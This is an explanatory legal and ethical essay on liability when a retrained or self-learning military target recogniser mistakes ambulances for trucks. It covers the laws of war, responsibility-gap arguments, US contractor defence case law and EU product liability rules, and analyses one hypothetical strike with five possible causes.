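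An update can change which precautions are feasible. If the test office finds that a new recogniser confuses ambulances with trucks, someone can warn the drone crew. The state could hardly excuse itself by arguing that only the test office knew, since the office and the crew both belong to the state. A party to Additional Protocol I may commit a separate breach if the update needed a weapons review and nobody carried one out.

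Criminal liability depends much more on what one person knew. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, it is a war crime to intentionally attack medical vehicles that display the protective emblem. An operator who honestly mistakes an ambulance for an ordinary truck has no such intention. For attacks on civilians, some international judgments have accepted recklessness as sufficient, meaning that the attacker knew of a serious risk and took it anyway. National military law can go further. In the United States, for example, a soldier can be guilty of dereliction of duty through simple neglect.

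A change notice can therefore turn what would have been an innocent mistake into an offence. An operator who confirms a striped ambulance as a truck on Monday, trusting a label that has always been reliable, has probably committed no crime. If a notice on Tuesday states that the new version mislabels striped ambulances, an operator who confirms the same label on Wednesday without checking has knowingly taken a risk.

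Additional Protocol I holds superiors responsible for a subordinate's breach if they had information from which they should have concluded it was coming and didn't take feasible steps to stop it. This rule is poorly suited to a faulty update because a drone is not a subordinate and can't commit a crime. If the operator made an innocent mistake, there may be no crime that the commander failed to prevent. A prosecutor would have to base the case on the commander's own decision, such as ordering the use of a version known to be unsafe.

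An article in The Cove argues that published Australian doctrine does not yet define the standard for a commander who has 90 seconds to act on an AI recommendation. The general test of what a reasonable commander would do still applies, and a reasonable commander should be more careful soon after an update. The article suggests flagging recommendations from a recently updated model. The flag wouldn't stop a strike, but it would require fuller records and could trigger a review afterwards.

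What people should know about a system can change within days. Kwik (2025), in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, imagines drones that kill civilians because the pattern on the civilians' traditional clothing causes a software error when viewed from one angle. The army had tested the drones on local clothing, so the first deaths are an accident. But over a month, several platoons report similar deaths. Kwik argues that the spirit of the laws of war requires armed forces to prevent a repetition once a risk becomes knowable, but accepts that the proposed cycle of reporting and reassessment may not be a binding legal duty.

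Ignorance of a fault may excuse an army only briefly. If a recogniser mislabels one type of ambulance 30% of the time and a fleet meets ten of them a week, the chance of at least one error in the first week is 97%. An army that checks and shares its results would probably learn of the problem soon afterwards. One that doesn't could remain unaware for months, but that would be a poor excuse because it chose not to check.

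### Whether learning machines leave a responsibility gap

Human Rights Watch (2015) argued that operators, commanders, programmers and manufacturers would all likely escape liability for harm caused by fully autonomous weapons. Philosophers had already argued that with some machines it would be unfair to hold any of these people responsible.

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible for a machine only if they can understand and predict what it will do and are free to act differently. The maker of a learning machine doesn't write all the rules it follows, and the machine may change them during use. Matthias concluded that neither the maker nor the operator can always predict its behaviour, so neither can fairly be held responsible for all of it. Society must then either give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic,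 or accept some harm for which nobody is responsible.

Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers, and considered whether the programmers, the commander or the machine could be held responsible. The programmers may have warned the buyer about the system's limits, and they don't control what it later learns. The commander didn't choose the target. The machine can't suffer, so punishing it would be meaningless. Sparrow held that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

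One reply is that people answer for the decision to field, update or keep using a system, even if they can't predict each of its actions. Suppose an official approves a drone that picks the wrong target once in 1,000 attacks. Over 3,000 attacks, the official should expect about three wrongful strikes. Nobody can know in advance which three, but the official chose to accept them and can be asked to justify that choice. The same is true of an official who approves a shell that sometimes lands off target.

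Sparrow could respond that a shell doesn't choose its target. That objection is serious for a machine that acts for its own reasons, as the imagined aircraft seems to, but much weaker for a recogniser that only labels pictures. Such a recogniser is more like a very complicated shell than a disobedient soldier.

Matthias's argument is harder to dismiss because it depends only on unpredictability, but it doesn't excuse most overnight updates. The new version is frozen, so people can test it before use. If 200 pictures of ambulances would have revealed an error, the error was predictable and somebody failed to test for it. Online learning is a stronger example for Matthias, since nobody can test parameters that don't exist yet. But officials may still be able to estimate how often the learning goes wrong. If they can't, fielding the system where an error could kill people is itself reckless.

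In the remaining case, people tested the system's learning thoroughly and its limits held, but it still made an error nobody could have foreseen. Calling this an accident is reasonable, but the victims' families may find that answer unsatisfactory because the armed force chose a machine it knew could have such accidents. The state can meet part of their complaint by paying compensation without waiting for proof of fault.

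Another reply is that responsibility can be shared. In *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013), Marcus Schulzke argued that military hierarchies already divide responsibility among the people who set the conditions in which others act. This fits a faulty update well, because the update may pass through a producer, a test body, a programme office, a commander and an operator. But each might be only slightly careless. Although together they caused three deaths, perhaps none of them did enough wrong to deserve punishment.

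Naming one person for each task in advance reduces this problem, because an investigator can then check whether that person did the task properly. It also protects operators, who are the easiest to blame because they used the system last, even though an operator with five seconds and no warning had less chance to prevent the harm than anyone else on the list.

### The American contractor defence

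American law can protect a producer from paying for a design that the government chose. The rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, survived a crash off the coast of Virginia in 1983 but couldn't get out and drowned. His father sued Sikorsky, the manufacturer, partly because the escape hatch opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. A jury awarded $725,000. By five votes to four, the Court held that state law can't make a supplier liable for a design defect in military equipment if:

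1. the government approved "reasonably precise specifications";
2. the equipment conformed to them; and
3. the supplier warned the government about dangers that the supplier knew of and the government didn't.

The Court reasoned that choosing a military design involves balancing safety against combat effectiveness, and that the law already protects the government from suits over such choices. If suppliers had to pay instead, they would raise their prices and the government would bear the cost anyway. The first two conditions ensure that a government officer considered the disputed feature. Without the third, a supplier could gain by keeping quiet about a danger. The defence can also apply to claims by civilians, and one of the Court's examples is a civilian who sues over the noise of fighter engines.

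The defence doesn't cover everything the government buys. If an official orders stock helicopters by model number, the government has no particular interest in which way the hatch opens. If the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only the cooling capacity, the manufacturer can meet that specification and still include a safety feature that state law requires.

Boyle's father also claimed that Sikorsky had badly repaired part of the flight controls. The appeals court rejected that claim because he hadn't shown that Sikorsky's work, rather than the Navy's, caused the alleged malfunction. A family suing over a recogniser that both a company and an army unit had retrained could lose for the same reason if nobody had kept the intermediate versions.

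In April 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court made clear in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) that a war zone doesn't automatically protect a contractor from lawsuits. The case concerned a suicide bomber who worked for a Fluor subcontractor at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. The Army found that Fluor had failed to supervise him as its contract required. The Court voted six to three to let an injured soldier's suit proceed, because *Boyle* protects a contractor only when the government directed the very thing the suit challenges. The dissenters feared that such trials would expose sensitive documents and put military decisions before a jury. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat* (2026) notes that Congress could still bar these suits by law.

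*Hencely* was about services, not equipment, but its reasoning matters for updates. A producer that hides a test result its contract requires it to disclose can't easily argue that the government told it to hide the result. A suit over the decision to strike would be much harder to win, because the military makes that decision.

### Whether learned behaviour still meets the specification

*Boyle* dealt with a hatch whose design did not change after the government approved it. No court seems to have decided how the government contractor defence applies to a product that learns after approval. The answer would depend largely on what the officials approved.

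| What the officials approved | Does the defence cover a new tendency to mistake ambulances for trucks? |
|---|---|
| A requirement to find 90% of military trucks, with nothing about ambulances | Probably not, because no officer considered the question |
| One frozen version, with its test results for ambulances | Probably, if the supplier hid nothing |
| A plan for retraining, with a limit on ambulance errors | Probably, as long as the errors stay within the limit |
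| A system that learns in flight | Uncertain |

In the last case, the producer would argue that the government asked for a system that changes, so any behaviour the approved learning process produces conforms to the specification. The victims would answer that an officer considered the ability to learn but never this behaviour. Their argument is closer to the Court's reason for the first two conditions. The producer's case improves if officials saw how often the learning went wrong, including with ambulances, and accepted that rate.

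Responsibility also depends on when the system has to meet its specification. Suppose the specification requires a drone to recognise ambulances with 95% accuracy. The drone meets this requirement on delivery but falls to 80% after a month of learning. The producer will argue that it passed the delivery test, while the victims will argue that it fell short on the day of the strike. A contract can settle this by stating whether the figure applies throughout the system's use or only to the version delivered.

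The duty to warn covers only the dangers the supplier knows about. A supplier that never tests its recogniser on ambulances has nothing to disclose about them, so the third condition could reward it for not testing. The specimen clause on updates would prevent this, because it requires test results for each critical group. The supplier of a learning system may also know of general tendencies, such as forgetting rare types of vehicle, without knowing which type the system will forget next. The supplier would be wise to disclose those tendencies too, and to repeat the warning with every update, because the government makes a new decision each time it approves one.

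### The European rules on products that change

European Union law gives victims much more help, at least on paper. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for death, injury and some kinds of property damage caused by defective products, including software, even if the manufacturers weren't careless. The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them.

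The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", but the old rules cover only products from before 9 December, so neither set of rules would have covered a product first sold on that day. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date.

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably didn't exist when it sold the product. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update, as long as these are within its control. A manufacturer that can still supply updates generally keeps that control. Courts must also consider any ability of the product to keep learning. In the recitals, which explain the directive's purpose, the European Union adds that a manufacturer that designs a product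 able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

These rules differ sharply from *Boyle*. Under *Boyle*, warning the government helps protect the supplier, but under the directive a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. The *Boyle* test also depends on what the supplier actually knew, while the directive excuses a manufacturer only if the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect. A producer that skipped an ordinary test on ambulances couldn't use that excuse. Under the directive, a victim can also recover just as much from the manufacturer when someone else, such as a careless commander, contributed to the harm.

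If an army unit retrains the recogniser, the producer may still be liable if it authorised or consented to the change. According to the recitals, merely making a change technically possible, or not forbidding it, doesn't amount to consent. The producer therefore takes on more risk if it invites units by contract to retrain the model with its tools than if it only supplies the file.

The directive also helps victims with evidence. Once a claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose the evidence it has, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The manufacturer can contest each of these presumptions. The court also presumes a defect if a log that the law required the product to keep is missing.

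Unlike the AI Act, the directive has no exception for military products. A company's sale of a drone to a European army is a commercial supply, so the directive appears to cover it. White & Case's *Navigating product liability in high-security sectors*, a law firm's alert, discusses how the directive and Germany's draft law to implement it affect high-security products. But several limits would matter in a war:

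- The product must reach the EU market or enter service in the EU. A drone that a European company builds for export and ships straight to a foreign army may fall outside the rules.
- An army that retrains its own drones probably doesn't become a manufacturer under the directive, because it isn't acting commercially.
- Only people can claim, not armed forces. An injured soldier could sue, but the army couldn't recover the cost of a destroyed drone.
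- A family bereaved in a foreign war would first have to show that a European court can hear the case and that the directive applies to it.
- The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product goes on sale. For a drone sold in 2027, a strike in 2039 would be too late unless a substantial modification had restarted the clock.

A court would also have to decide how much safety the public may expect from a weapon. A missile isn't defective simply because it kills. A court could more plausibly find a defect in a recogniser that misidentifies clearly marked ambulances as military trucks, but no rulings under the directive confirm this.

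### One strike with five different causes

Suppose the retrained recogniser is on an attack drone whose operator must confirm every target. It labels an ambulance with orange stripes a military truck. The ambulance has a red cross on its roof, but the operator would have to zoom in to see it, and the usual checks don't require that. The operator confirms the target, and the missile kills three people. The old version never made this mistake in tests. In the first four cases, the new version mislabels 30 in 100 ambulances of this type. Those cases differ in how far the warning about the error got.

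Suppose the producer found the 30 errors and hid them. The test body had no pictures of these ambulances and no reason to think it needed them. The producer should be liable for damages. It doesn't meet *Boyle*'s third condition, and under the European rules it would be liable even if it had hidden nothing. The employees who hid the result might also face charges of fraud or causing death, depending on the country. The commander and operator acted reasonably on the information they had. The state's position is less clear, because the law doesn't automatically treat the state as knowing what a private company hid.

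Suppose the producer reported the errors, but the test body looked only at overall accuracy, which had improved, and cleared the update. Nobody warned the crew. The state has a weak defence because one of its own offices had the information. Because it reported the errors, the producer has a good defence in America, but not in Europe. The testers probably committed no crime, though they could face discipline. If they skipped the subgroup because officials had cut their staff and refused them more time, much of the blame belongs to those officials.

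In the third case, the test body wrote a clear notice, and the commander read it but waived the briefing. The commander knew about the danger and knew that the operator didn't, so the operator is the person least to blame. An attack in progress might justify skipping 20 minutes of practice, but it would hardly justify skipping a half-minute radio message. The state answers for the commander's failure to take a feasible precaution. The commander could face a charge of dereliction, or a more serious charge where the law treats recklessness as sufficient for one.

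Suppose instead that the operator passed the briefing but then ignored it, despite having time to zoom in. The operator is now the main person who must answer for the harm, probably for neglect of duty, and the state is again responsible for its soldier's conduct. An investigator should still check what other operators did. If one in 20 skipped the check, the fault looks personal, but if 18 in 20 did, the procedure wasn't working and the commander should have noticed from the drones' logs.

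In the last case, the approved version recognises these ambulances correctly, but the drone adjusted its own parameters during the flight and began to confuse them with trucks. The officials who allowed it to learn after activation must justify that decision with the evidence they had about how often such learning goes wrong. They are the people most to blame if they had little evidence, but perhaps nobody is to blame if they had good evidence and the limits held. If the directive applies, the producer would probably be liable under it for having designed the drone to change in this way. The outcome under *Boyle* is uncertain.

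An investigator could tell these cases apart only with the right records.

| Cause | Records that would prove it | What a missing record would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The producer hid the result | Its internal test logs, the report it delivered and the fingerprint of the tested version | Whether it knew about the errors |
| The test body skipped the subgroup | The producer's warning with proof of receipt, the test plan and the scores for each group | Whether the warning arrived |
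| The commander waived the briefing | The notice, the override log and the reason given at the time | Whether there was a real emergency |
| The operator ignored the briefing | The practice result, the video as the operator saw it and a log of zooming and confirmation | Whether the operator had time to check |
| The system learned in flight | The approved file, the parameters at the moment of the strike and a log of what the system learned | Whether the error was new or had been there all along |

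In the last case, investigators would run the recorded video through both the approved file and the saved parameters to see whether only the saved parameters mislabel the ambulance. The Cove proposes that units record, for each AI-assisted strike, the model used, its confidence score, the checks people made and any doubts about the training data. The record should also include the version's fingerprint.

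Every record needs a reliable timestamp, because liability depends on what people knew before the strike. Suppose the learning drone's error was unforeseeable, and the unit reports it that evening. Two days later, another drone of the same type learns the same error and hits a second ambulance. The officials who received the report and kept the learning switched on can't call the second strike unforeseeable. If the report never left the unit, investigators would have to find out who should have sent it.
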